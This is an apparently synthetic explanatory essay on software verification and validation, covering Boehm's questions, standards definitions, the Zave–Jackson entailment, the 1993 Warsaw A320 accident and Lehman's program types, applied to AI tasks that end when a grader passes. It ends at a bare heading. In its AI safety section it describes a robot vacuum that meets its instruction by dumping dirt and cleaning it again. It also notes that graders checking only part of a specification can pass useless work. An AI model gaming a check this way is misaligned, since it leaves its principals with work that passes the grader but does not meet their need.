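# Verification and validation in software engineering, and what they show about bounded AI tasks

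## Boehm's two questions and how the terms are defined

In software engineering, verification means checking that a product agrees with its specification, and validation means establishing that it meets the need it was ordered to meet. Engineers often abbreviate the pair as "V&V". The two differ because a specification is someone's account of how the product must behave, and that account can be wrong about what the users need. A team can therefore build exactly what the specification describes and deliver something of little use. The distinction took its usual form in the late 1970s. It has a new application in AI tasks that end as soon as a stated test passes. The test then serves as the specification, and it is not obvious that any such test can also cover the need.

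The difference between verification and validation is usually summarised in two questions. The question for verification is "Are we building the product right?", and the question for validation is "Are we building the right product?" Both come from Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace and defence company TRW. Boehm (1979) presented them at the EURO IFIP conference in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*. Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, brought them to a wider audience in the first issue of the magazine IEEE Software. He wrote them in the first person singular, as in "am I building the right product?", and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, on GlobalSpec, quotes them that way. Later writers mostly changed the "I" to "we".

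Boehm also tied each word to a Latin root, and the roots are more informative than the slogan. Verification, from *veritas* (truth), establishes that a product corresponds to its specification. Validation, from *valere* (to be worth), establishes that the product is fit for its operational mission. Chambers' *Verification & Validation*, a consultancy's explainer, explains the words the same way and uses the Wright brothers as an example. An inspector could have compared the Flyer with its specification on the ground, but only validation could settle whether it would fly. An engineer can check correspondence by comparing the product with its specification, but the product's worth depends on the mission, and so on whose mission it is and where they carry it out.

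Boehm considered the second question part of the engineer's job. In a survey of the field from the same year as the conference paper, Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that engineers who turn an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program have not met their full responsibility. They must also help to find an appropriate set of specifications and make sure that the result is useful. He gave the example of a team that did what he called a beautiful job of structured programming on an order-processing system. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

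### Four criteria for a specification

The titles of Boehm's two papers on the subject refer to specifications, not programs. He advised examining specifications before anyone writes code, and he gave four criteria for doing so. A specification is complete when every part is present and fully worked out, with no "to be determined" entries and no references to nonexistent documents. It is consistent when its provisions do not conflict with one another or with the documents that govern it. It is feasible when the specified system's lifetime benefits exceed its lifetime costs. It is testable when someone can identify an affordable way to check whether the finished software satisfies it.

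A careful reader with the right documents can do much of the checking for completeness and consistency. But judging feasibility, as Boehm defined it, involves estimating a system's lifetime benefits. This requires some idea of who will use the system and what they will do with it, so feasibility is already partly a matter of validation.

Testability is the most important criterion for tasks with a stated end. The complaint that people write untestable specifications was already old when Boehm repeated it. He took it from a 1961 article by W. A. Hosier, along with the example "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." Boehm still found requirements for an "appropriate response" in his students' term papers on recent projects around Los Angeles. A few years later, in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) recommended checking for testability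 to expose wording that looks definite but allows conflicting readings. Two rows from his small table of conversions follow.

| Not testable | Testable |
|---|---|
| The system shall respond to status queries in real time | Type A queries: response within 2 seconds; type B: within 10 seconds; type C: within 2 minutes |
| The system shall have adequate core (memory) capacity for growth | The system shall have an added 25% of contiguous core capacity for growth |

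The testable versions in the right-hand column are better to build from, because two people who disagree about what "real time" means can still agree on whether 2 seconds have passed. But somebody had to choose the 2 seconds, and nothing in the testable version shows whether that was a good choice. In the table's remaining row, the untestable version requires accuracy "sufficient to support mission planning", and the testable version replaces this with two tolerances for position, one along the orbit and one off it. This leaves out the purpose of the requirement, so a tester who has only the testable version cannot tell whether the system is accurate enough for mission planning.

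Boehm did not always keep to his own definitions. The second of his seven principles is "perform continuous validation", by which he meant finding errors of every kind as early as possible, including ambiguous specifications and inconsistent interfaces. Much of that work is verification as his two questions define it.

### A clinic, a text message and four cases

An invented example helps keep the terms apart. A clinic has 1,000 appointments a month, and patients miss 12% of them, or 120. The manager orders a service that texts each patient 24 hours before their appointment, hoping to cut the rate to 9%, or 90 missed appointments.

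What the manager wants to be true in the world, a rate of 9%, is the requirement. The specification is a statement of how the service must behave, precise enough to check: for every appointment in the calendar, send one text to the number on file 24 hours before the start, give or take five minutes. The link between the two consists of domain assumptions, claims about the world that must hold if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. In the clinic's case these are that the numbers on file are current, that patients read their texts, and that a good share of the missed appointments come from forgetting. The supplier's programmers can make the specification true by their own work. They cannot make a patient free on Tuesday morning. (Many of the documents quoted below use "requirement" for both things. Where they write "specified requirements", they usually mean what is here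 the specification.)

Verification and validation can each succeed or fail, which gives four cases.

| | Meets the need (validated) | Does not meet the need (not validated) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the specification (verified)** | Every text goes out on time, and patients miss 90 appointments | Every text goes out on time, and patients still miss 120, mostly because they cannot get away from work |
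| **Departs from the specification (not verified)** | A fault sends the texts 48 hours ahead; patients use the extra day to rearrange things, and they miss 90 | The service skips half the patients, and patients still miss 120 |

The top-right case is the familiar worry, and the order-processing system probably belongs there. The bottom-left case gets less attention and is in some ways more instructive. The service does what the clinic wanted, but it is faulty according to the order, the only document anyone signed. A conscientious programmer who fixes the fault will make the service match the order again and may cause missed appointments to rise again. The sensible fix is to change the order, but nobody will think of that unless they have looked at the appointments as well as the texts.

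The two checks also draw on different evidence. To place the service in the upper or the lower row, an engineer reads the log of sent messages, which takes an afternoon. To place it in the left or the right column, the clinic has to run the service for a month or more and count who fails to turn up. Such a count is an outcome measure, a measurement, taken in use, of the effect that the product was supposed to have. (The table supposes that any fall in the count is due to the texts. In a real clinic someone would have to show that.)

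### What the standards did with the words

Boehm's two questions have lasted well as a slogan. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), a work on automated prototyping with language models, still uses them to introduce verification and validation. The formal definitions in the standards have changed more, which matters because contracts and audits cite the standards rather than the slogan.

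The definitions closest to Boehm's are in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard on the life cycle of systems. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, gives the wording of the 2015 edition in two entries. *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as a set of activities that compares a system or one of its elements with the characteristics required of it. *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as a set of activities that gives confidence that the system can accomplish its intended use, goals and objectives in the environment where it will operate. A trial of the reminder service on the supplier's own staff, with their own phones, would not meet the condition about the environment.

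In the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification and validation, engineers verify the products of each project phase by determining at its end whether they satisfy the conditions set at its start. Validation requires that the software satisfy the system requirements allocated to it, solve the right problem, and satisfy intended use and user needs. The abstract (IEEE, 2004) separates the two terms more clearly, tying verification to the requirements of an activity and validation to intended use and user needs. The fuller definition of validation is slightly awkward because its first condition is agreement with a document, and a supplier in a hurry can demonstrate that without addressing the other conditions.

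An earlier IEEE glossary, from 1990, had gone further. It defined validation as evaluating a system, during or at the end of development, to determine whether it satisfies specified requirements. *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a set of teaching notes, gives almost the same definition, credits it to the Capability Maturity Model (a scheme for rating how well organisations develop software) and places Boehm's questions directly beneath it, although the two do not match. In the glossary, both terms refer to agreement with a document, and they differ in timing. Verification compares each phase with the one before, while validation compares the whole product with the specified requirements. By that definition, the clinic's service would count as validated as soon as the texts went out on time, even with 120 patients still missing. The glossary's joint entry for "verification and validation"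 did include finding out whether the requirements were complete and correct, but its definition of "validation" alone no longer did.

ISO's general vocabulary for quality management has nearly the same problem. It defines verification as confirming that specified requirements have been met, and validation as confirming that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met. The distinction depends on the words "intended use". Evidently to keep readers from missing this, SEBoK adds "stakeholder" in brackets before "requirements" in one definition and "system" in the other, to show whose requirements each means.

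Some writers deliberately use the words in other ways, which does no harm as long as they say so. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) uses "verification" for both activities. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College reserve it for formal techniques that assess a product against its specification, and warn that the terminology is not standardized.

### Armstrong's complaint

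Jim Armstrong, of the Stevens Institute of Technology, thought that by 2011 loose use of the term was doing harm. In *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, a talk to the symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Armstrong (2011) found conflicting definitions in textbooks and official manuals. NASA's guidebook defined validation as assurance that a system accomplishes its purpose. A well-known textbook by Blanchard and Fabrycky defined it as assurance that the design meets all the requirements the customer initially specified. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2006 manual limited the word to checking that the requirements are correct and complete, and covered the rest of the activity elsewhere under other names. One of the clearest statements came from a buyer, North Dakota's human services department, which sought assurance in a call for bids that a new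 Medicaid system would meet the current and planned needs of the office that would use it.

During appraisals, engineers told Armstrong that they did not do validation because the customer did. The Project Management Institute's definitions give this some support, since they describe verification as often internal and validation as often involving external customers. When Armstrong asked his students to name validation risks and early ways of reducing them, they mostly named technical risks to the specification. Their remedies were extra testing against the specification and more design margin. Few proposed visiting the site or showing a prototype to the people who would operate the system. Armstrong also described an attempt to validate a requirement on the maximum delivery time of a message. The discussion focused on whether this requirement might conflict with another that allowed some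 data to be lost, since a lost message has, in effect, an infinite delivery time. This was a good point about consistency between the requirements, but nobody considered whether the specified time made any difference to operations.

Armstrong guessed that this happens because many engineers are convergent thinkers and because they tend to focus on the target, which is the specification. One effect he listed was products that do not work in the real world. His evidence is his experience as a teacher, presented on slides without counts or a comparison group, and he offers no separate evidence for the claim about failed products. The classroom pattern is still believable, partly because it is easy to reproduce. If you ask people what could go wrong with the reminder service, most will first think of texts that fail to send.

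### One check, two names

Some of the confusion is understandable, because whether a check is verification or validation depends on which document the checker takes as given.

Suppose the supplier's designer turns the clinic's order into an instruction sheet for a programmer: once an hour, find the appointments that start between 24 and 25 hours from now, and text those patients. The programmer's code does exactly this. A test of the assembled service on a sample calendar then shows that some texts go out almost an hour early, although the order allows only five minutes. The test is validation for the programmer, whose specification was the sheet, because the code matches the sheet and the test shows that the sheet misstated what the order required. The same test is verification for the clinic, whose specification is the order, and the service has failed it.

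The same thing happens one level up. If the manager writes "no more than 90 missed appointments a month" into the contract, the monthly count becomes a check against a document. The remaining validation question is whether 90 was the right target, since the clinic presumably cares about patients getting treated rather than the figure itself.

The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) allows for this by defining verification as checking whether the products of one activity meet the specifications set by earlier activities. A grid by Scukanec and van Gaasbeek, which Armstrong reproduced, instead separates what is examined (requirements or a product) from the kind of examination (verification or validation). Engineers verify requirements by checking their quality as requirements, and validate them by asking whether they represent what the customer needs. They verify a product by gathering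 objective evidence that it satisfies the requirements, and validate it by having representative operators use it in a representative environment. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) also separates requirements from systems. It treats verification and validation as ways of building knowledge, and sets out to prove when they can overlap and when they must stay distinct.

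Once the parties have agreed on what counts as the specification and whose need matters, each check is either verification or validation. In this report, the specification means the instructions given to the person or system doing the work, and the need is that of the person who gave them.

### Testing, certification and the validation set

Testing, in the narrow sense, is running a product to see what it does. It serves both verification and validation, but neither relies on it alone. Old Dominion University's *Verification and Validation* describes code review, proof and static analysis (examining a program without running it) as alternatives or supplements to testing. A passed test is also weaker evidence that a product meets its specification than people tend to assume. Boehm reported a comparison by William Howden in which the best of eight testing and analysis methods found 18 of the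 28 errors in a common sample of programs.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. The criteria are written down, so the certifier's work is mostly verification. A certificate that the reminder service handles patient data lawfully would be useful, but it would not be evidence that the service reduces missed appointments.

The "validation set" of machine learning is used for verification in Boehm's sense. It is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model or choose its settings. Suppose the clinic's supplier trains a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and measures its accuracy on 200 past appointments kept out of training. A good score shows that the predictions agree with the recorded answers, which stand in for a specification. Validation would mean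 checking whether the clinic loses fewer appointments after it begins to act on the predictions, which can't be determined from the held-back data.

### The two questions in AI safety

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark applied Boehm's two questions to AI safety in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a survey of open problems that accompanied a widely signed open letter. They divided the technical problems of making AI robust into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against manipulation, and human control over a system already in operation. Their example of a validity problem, taken from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The instruction specifies the amount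 of dirt cleaned up when it should have specified the state of the floor, so the robot can satisfy it perfectly by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Their paper describes "validity" as ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences, which differs slightly from Boehm's validation. This emphasis suits a literature about accidents, but it misses systems that cause no harm and also fail to achieve their purpose. A reminder service that sends every text without reducing missed appointments has done nothing unwanted, so it would be valid on their description. It would still fail Boehm's validation, because the clinic bought it to reduce missed appointments.

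### Bounded tasks and completion conditions

A bounded task has limits on scope, time and resources, and ends when the work passes a stated test, called the completion condition. Suppose the clinic's manager gives the reminder service to an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs programs on its own. The agent may change only the service's code, and it has eight hours and a fixed computing budget. It stops when an automated grader, a program that checks work without a person, has loaded 1,000 made-up appointments and found 1,000 texts, each sent within five minutes of the right time.

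That completion condition consists entirely of verification, and it meets Boehm's standard of testability about as well as any condition can. The task ends when the grader passes the work. Acceptance is a further step, in which the manager herself decides to take the delivered work as finished. She may first want user acceptance testing, in which the people who will use the service, or others standing in for them, try it out.

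She could instead have written that the task ends when patients miss no more than 90 appointments in a month. This is also a stated test, and a program could run it on the clinic's records. But even if the agent finished the code by lunchtime, the task would stay open for at least a month while the clinic waited to see whether a thousand patients turned up.

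## How a correct program can fail to meet the need

When the clinic's reminder service sends every text on time and 120 patients still miss their appointments, a programmer can search the code for weeks without finding a fault, because the mistake lies in how the program relates to the clinic's needs. The most widely taught account of such mistakes comes from Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist who worked with him on formal methods, the mathematical description and checking of software. Zave recalls that they were both puzzled by what requirements mean and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood this better. The resulting work includes Jackson's 1995 conference keynote, "The World and the Machine", and their joint 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering".

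### The world and the machine

The machine, in their account, is the computer-based product a project sets out to build. The world, or environment, is the part of reality the project is about. The two share a limited number of events. The reminder service can read the clinic's calendar and pass a text to the phone network, but it has no access to a patient's memory, her employer or her bus. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, calls these parts of the world "private phenomena" and points out that requirements are mostly about them. The clinic ordered the service because patients miss appointments, but the service has no direct contact with those patients.

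"Four Dark Corners" sorts statements by grammatical mood, and *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, gives its definitions. An indicative statement describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it, while an optative statement describes the world as someone would like the machine to make it. Domain assumptions are indicative and requirements are optative. A specification is also optative, but a programmer must be able to implement it directly. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a worked example by Jackson and Zave, therefore requires that every event in a specification be one the machine shares with the world, and that the machine control whatever the specification constrains. A specification can include "send a text 24 hours before the appointment" but not "the patient attends", because the patient controls attendance.

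According to Jackson (1997) in *The meaning of requirements*, a specification of this kind lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This is convenient, but it also means that a good programmer can build the wrong thing without noticing.

The relation between the three kinds of statement fits on one line:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊨ means "entails": there is no possible situation in which D and S are both true and R is false. A separate claim covers the code:

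P ⊨ S

Here P is the program running on a particular computer, and the claim is that P satisfies the specification. If both lines hold and D is in fact true, the requirement will be met when the clinic switches the service on.

Teachers disagree about whether the first line is validation or verification. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), calls it the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", while Easterbrook counts it as verification. The verification label fits in one respect, because the entailment holds or fails between written statements and so can be checked at a desk, as in much verification. But the entailment compares the specification with the requirement, whereas Boehm's verification compares the product with the specification. In Boehm's sense, checking the entailment is one step in validation, and that step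 is worth little if D is false.

### The clinic's assumptions, with numbers

In the clinic's case R is the target of no more than 90 missed appointments a month, and S is the order for the texts. The assumptions that join them are that the number on file is current, that the patient reads the text in time, and that the patient can still rearrange the day and come. As they stand, these entail nothing about 90 appointments, because no one has claimed that they hold for every patient. They need numbers. Suppose that, of the 120 patients who would have missed an appointment, 90% have a current number on file, 80% of those read the text, and 40% of those who read it can still come. The service then rescues 120 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 patients, or about 35, and 85 appointments are missed. The requirement holds. If the last share is 20%, the service rescues about 17 patients, and the clinic still has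 103 missed appointments. (Even this arithmetic needs a further assumption, that nobody who would have come stays away because of the text.)

Suppose the supplier proves that the program sends the right text at the right time for every calendar the clinic could have. The proof establishes P ⊨ S, and is far better evidence of it than a test on 1,000 made-up appointments. But the three percentages appear in neither the program nor S, so the proof would be the same in the month with 85 missed appointments as in the month with 103. It has no bearing on whether D is true, whether D and S entail R, or whether R was worth wanting.

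The clinic can influence some of these assumptions but not others. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's appreciation of Jackson's work, separates expectations, which prescribe how people or other parts of the world should behave even though the machine cannot make them, from domain hypotheses, which only describe the world. It is an expectation that patients will read the text and tell the clinic when their number changes, and the receptionist can encourage them to do both. It is a hypothesis that many patients miss appointments because they forget, and the clinic cannot make it true by instructing patients.

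### The landing at Warsaw

The standard example of a false domain assumption is the accident involving a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft, arriving from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The facts below come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

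An A320 slows down on the ground using ground spoilers (panels on the wing that destroy lift), thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight could be disastrous, so the aircraft's automatic systems kept both locked until they detected certain signs of a landing. The main signs came from the shock absorbers of the two main landing gears, each of which needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to register as compressed.

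| Device | Condition for use | What happened, in seconds after the first recorded contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears | Unlocked at 9, fully out at 11 |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | Unlocked at 9, at full effect by 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed at both gears above 80% of a computed reference speed | Began to work at about 13 |

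The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and flew the approach fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had since turned and was behind them. They banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right gear touched first, 770 metres along a runway of 2,800 metres. The crew evidently thought they were down. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not respond, and moved the reverser levers to full four seconds after the first contact. But the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left shock absorber did not register as compressed until nine seconds after the right, when 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

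The formula shows what went wrong with the lock on the reversers. The requirement was, roughly, that the crew can use reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway. The specification was to unlock the reversers when, and only when, both shock absorbers were compressed. The assumption connecting them has two parts. The first, that nothing compresses both shock absorbers in flight, held. The second, that an aircraft on the runway compresses both, was false for nine seconds. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, attributed the delay to the design of the braking logic, and reported no departure from that design.

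Textbooks usually tell a slightly different story. In Easterbrook's version, which he credits to Jackson, the software enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors detect that the wheels are turning, and the false assumption is that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. It makes a neat example because one can picture the wheels skimming over the water. According to the Main Commission, however, wheel speed had no part in unlocking the reversers. It mattered for the brakes, and it was an alternative way of unlocking the spoilers, so water on the runway may well have delayed both. (The commission was not quite consistent about the brakes. Its description of the system gives the condition in the table, but its account of the landing has them waiting for 72 knots.)

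A second correction is that the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed much too far along the runway, with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, when they could still have gone around for another attempt. The commission listed the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operations manual as factors that affected the crew's actions. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) modelled the landing, partly from his own estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. He calculated that the aircraft would have stopped within 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, if one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to start the braking sequence. He also calculated that if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, both shock absorbers would have compressed in a level landing and the aircraft would have stopped within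 about 2,225 metres. He thought it unhelpful to look for a single cause. That seems right, since the assumption about the shock absorbers was false that afternoon partly because of how the crew flew.

### Three places to look

A product can fail its users because the program departs from the specification, because a domain assumption is false, or because the requirement does not express what they need. Each of these failures needs a different kind of evidence. If the domain assumptions (D) and the specification (S) do not entail the requirement (R), the error counts as a problem with the assumptions, because D lacks an assumption that would complete the entailment, and that missing assumption may be false.

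| Place of failure | An example at the clinic | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The service skips patients who have two appointments on one day | Proof, or tests against the specification |
| Assumption | Most patients who miss appointments cannot leave work | Observation of the world, such as calls to those who missed one |
| Requirement | Patients cancel the evening before, so the count falls to 90, but their slots stay empty | Judgement by the people whose need it is |

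The monthly count could stay at 120 in either of the first two cases, so it does not show which one occurred. In the third case, the count looks like success.

For the second row, the essay *Engineering and software engineering* uses a radiotherapy system as its example. To find out whether such a system succeeds, someone has to check whether patients receive the prescribed doses in the right places and whether the staff ever confuse one patient with another, because examining the software will not settle it.

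The third row is easier to see in van Lamsweerde's example of an automatic handbrake. The requirement is that the brake be released when the engine speed rises, because drivers press the accelerator when they want to set off. But the engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. Put the two statements together, and a controller that meets its requirement perfectly will release the brake of a parked car because somebody inside felt hot. Here the stated requirement was a stand-in for what drivers wanted. (Had the engineers written "release the brake when the driver wants to leave", the same mistake would have appeared as a false assumption about why engines speed up.)

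Easterbrook treats the second and third rows alike, arguing that validation is always subjective because two people may disagree about the facts of the domain as well as about the requirements. This seems too broad, since two receptionists who disagree about whether the phone numbers are current can ring fifty of them and find out. If two managers disagree about whether a late cancellation is as bad as a missed appointment, more facts may help, but in the end one of them has to decide what the clinic is trying to achieve.

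### Bell and Thayer's counts

Bell and Thayer (1976), of Boehm's company TRW, made an early attempt to count the mistakes in the documents themselves. They studied two projects in *Software Requirements*. They used "software requirements" to mean descriptions of the functions that software must perform, which is close to a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense.

The smaller project was an exercise in Boehm's graduate class at the University of California, Los Angeles. One team of students turned a one-paragraph request for a student employment system into 48 pages of requirements, and another team tried to design the system from them. Senior TRW staff thought the document was better than most, but the design team filed 20 reports describing 32 problems. Boehm, who watched the meetings, estimated that there were more than 50.

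The larger project was a ballistic missile defence system of a million machine instructions. Its requirements filled 2,500 pages with about 8,250 paragraphs. Reviews in 1973 and 1975 produced 722 reports and found 972 distinct problems, about 12 for every 100 paragraphs. "Incorrect" was the largest category in both reviews and in the student project, with over 30% of the problems each time. Between the two reviews, the share of problems that reviewers put down to unclear wording fell from 25.4% to 9.3%, a drop Bell and Thayer attributed to experience.

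The data cover only two projects, one of them coursework, and Bell and Thayer had to categorize most of the problems from written descriptions. They believed that their counts were too low for the industry, because only disciplined projects keep such records and people report only problems they are willing to defend. A more serious limit here is that the problems came from reviewers and designers. Neither system was in use, and Bell and Thayer wrote that they still hoped for data from operation. Their "incorrect" category also mixes wrong equations and untestable provisions with errors about the physical situation, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 972 were false domain assumptions. The counts show that specifications contain many errors that careful readers can find, but do not indicate how many errors such readers would miss.

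Slides by Daniel Jackson (2007), a computer scientist at MIT, attribute more than 90% of software failures to poor understanding of requirements and fewer than 3% to bugs in code. Bell and Thayer's data cannot support a claim that strong. The closest figure in their paper, from another TRW study, is that up to 12% of the errors found in the code of large systems began in the requirements and went unnoticed until testing. The two figures could both be true, since Jackson's is about failures in use and the TRW figure is about errors caught in testing.

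One of Bell and Thayer's examples does resemble the Warsaw accident. A module may meet its stated response time for normal inputs, while unusual inputs arrive so often that the average response time becomes unacceptable. Bell and Thayer argued that the module's designers could hardly be expected to consider such sequences unless the requirements mentioned them.

### If the assumptions are written down

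One could object that if the problem comes from unstated assumptions, engineers can solve it simply by writing them down. Validation would then become more verification: engineers would check the program against S, check by logic that D and S entail R, and check each item of D against the facts. Easterbrook says the entailment could be checked automatically if the statements were precise enough.

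The objection is largely right about what there is to gain. The clinic's third assumption, once it has a number, can be tested before anyone writes code. The manager could have someone ring 50 of the patients who missed an appointment last month. If only ten say that a reminder would have brought them in, she has grounds to expect about 103 missed appointments, not 85, and she has found this out in a day or two instead of after a month's trial. (Patients may be too polite to give the clinic their real reasons, but that is a problem with any survey.)

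Numbers would also have been useful in Warsaw. By Leyman's reckoning, the braking logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in windshear, so comparing the two figures would have shown a thin margin of 3 knots in gusty weather. The aircraft was flying about 29 knots above the normal speed when it began its landing.

A written assumption can still be false, and a test can share it. If a simulator always compresses both shock absorbers on touchdown, the braking logic will pass every simulated landing. Jackson and Zave also require a "designation" for each basic term, which the University of Waterloo's page defines as an informal description of what the term means in the environment. For example, someone has to decide in ordinary language whether a patient who arrives 20 minutes late has missed the appointment before the formula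 can describe the clinic.

The list may also be incomplete. Easterbrook asks, not very seriously, what would happen if mice stowed away in the wheel compartments and used the wheels for exercise in flight. His point is that engineers can always think of another circumstance that would break an assumption, so they have to judge which ones are worth guarding against. A written criterion for when the list is long enough would need its own justification, and so would that justification. R is also something that a person wants, so logic can show that R follows from the rest of the formula, but not that the clinic was right to ask for it.

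The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study whether crews could be allowed to use both regardless of the logic's criteria. An override would help in landings that nobody had anticipated, because a pilot can see the runway. It would also let a pilot deploy the reversers in the air by mistake, which the lock was meant to prevent.

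## Tasks in which passing the check is meeting the need

The reminder service and the Airbus's braking logic both relied on assumptions about the world outside the machine, but some tasks hardly depend on that world. If someone wants the lowest common multiple of 12 and 18 and a program answers 36, anyone can confirm that 36 is the smallest positive number divisible by both. That check also establishes that the answer meets the need, so there is nothing left to find out in use. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied programming at IBM in the late 1960s, devised a classification that helps distinguish such tasks from others.

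### Lehman's three types

In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) wanted to explain why programs need so much changing after delivery. He put maintenance at some 70% of what the United States spent on programs in 1977. He sorted programs by their relation to the world. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) collects his definitions and examples.

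A specification completely defines what an S-type program must do. Lehman's examples include calculating the lowest common multiple and solving the eight queens puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The programmer's only concern is to solve the problem as stated.

With a P-type program, the problem may be just as precise, but the solution has to be approximate. Lehman's example is chess. The rules are complete, and in principle a program could find the best move by listing every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. No computer can finish that list, so a practical program looks some way ahead and estimates the rest.

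An E-type program mechanises a human activity and becomes part of it, as operating systems, inventory systems and stock-trading programs do. A trading program can move the prices it responds to. Lehman and Ramil (2003) wrote more generally in *Software Evolution* that installing and using a system changes both the application and the domain in which the system operates.

Lehman was interested in change, but his types also help show when a task is complete. In an S-type task the requirement is the specification, so in the formula D, S ⊨ R, S entails R without help from the domain assumptions D. Passing a check that covers the whole specification therefore shows that the requirement is met. A short program can check a proposed solution to the eight queens puzzle this way by examining all 28 pairs of queens. A program that must find the lowest common multiple of any two integers is harder to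 check. Its programmer needs a proof that it works for every pair, because 1,000 correct answers do not rule out a wrong one for the next pair.

For a P-type task, a check can show that a program is correct only relative to a model of the problem. Suppose a chess program is required to look six moves ahead, score each position by a given formula and play the move with the best score. A tester can confirm that the program does this, but the moves will be good only if the formula is a good guide to winning. A thousand games against strong opponents would be a better test, but still an approximate one, because those opponents stand in for all the others.

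For an E-type task, the result of a check holds only for a time. Suppose the clinic's count falls to 90 missed appointments in the first month, which is about the best evidence the manager could have. Patients who receive reliable reminders may then stop writing appointments in their diaries, and a receptionist who sees fewer gaps may stop keeping a list of people who could fill them. Six months later, the people receiving the same texts behave differently, partly because of the texts. Rickard's *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes Lehman's law of continuing change, which holds that an E-type program keeps changing or becomes steadily less useful.

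The evidence for the law is modest. It came at first from IBM's OS/360 operating system and later from other large systems, and Lehman and Ramil acknowledged that a shortage of data limits the statistics. But completion raises a smaller issue than the long-run course of large systems. If using a product can make a domain assumption false, then a check from before delivery can go out of date. (Lehman expected P-type programs to need constant revision too, because the world changes whether or not the program has any part in it.)

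### Four borderline cases

Lehman described an S-type program as static when one can legitimately treat the stated problem as all that matters. One cannot tell from the specification whether this is legitimate, because that depends on why someone wants the result.

Whether passing the check meets the need depends on the purpose of the task as well as what it asks for. Suppose someone asks a program for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The program returns 89 and 97, and multiplying them confirms the answer. If the person needs the factors to break a toy encryption key built on 8,633, the answer meets the need. But if a teacher set the problem to find out whether a pupil can factor, the pupil could pass the same check by copying the answer from a table, and the teacher still wouldn't know whether the pupil can factor.

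In a programming contest, the judges run each program on hidden inputs and accept it if every output is correct and arrives in time. The rules award points for acceptance, so a contestant who wants points meets her need by passing the check. Someone who wants to use the program afterwards has a different need, because a program that crashes on empty lists can still earn the points if the judges didn't test one.

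Sorting a client's records seems to be an S-type task. The output must contain exactly the records in the input, arranged in the chosen order. The first condition matters because a grader that checks only the order will pass a program that deletes everything. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Laws of Program Evolution*, lists sorting as P-type, but it describes that type as well-defined and precisely specified, which fits Lehman's S-type better. The difficulty is in choosing the order. The client wants her staff to find people quickly, but Swedish puts Ö after Z while German usually files it with O, and "de la Cruz" could go under D or C. Once she has chosen, a program can check the result completely, but whether she chose well depends on where her staff look for a name.

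The clinic's reminder service is E-type because it becomes part of how patients keep appointments. Yet the core of its code only turns a calendar into a list of phone numbers and sending times. Writing that function is an S-type task for the programmer, and a proof that it meets its specification could complete the task. But the clinic uses the function within a system whose success depends on patients.

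*Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary on Adrian Colyer's blog, quotes Lehman's claim that engineers can always keep dividing a P-type or E-type system until every module can be an S-type program. If he was right, any project can consist entirely of tasks with conclusive checks, although the project as a whole still lacks one. Suppose the service has three modules with specifications S1, S2 and S3, and programmers prove each module correct. The clinic also needs D, S1, S2, S3 ⊨ R to hold, and no module's specification includes that claim. Whoever divided the work is responsible for it. Lehman acknowledged this limit when he wrote that an E-type program could be "formally correct but useless".

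### Machine-checked proofs and Erdős problem 124

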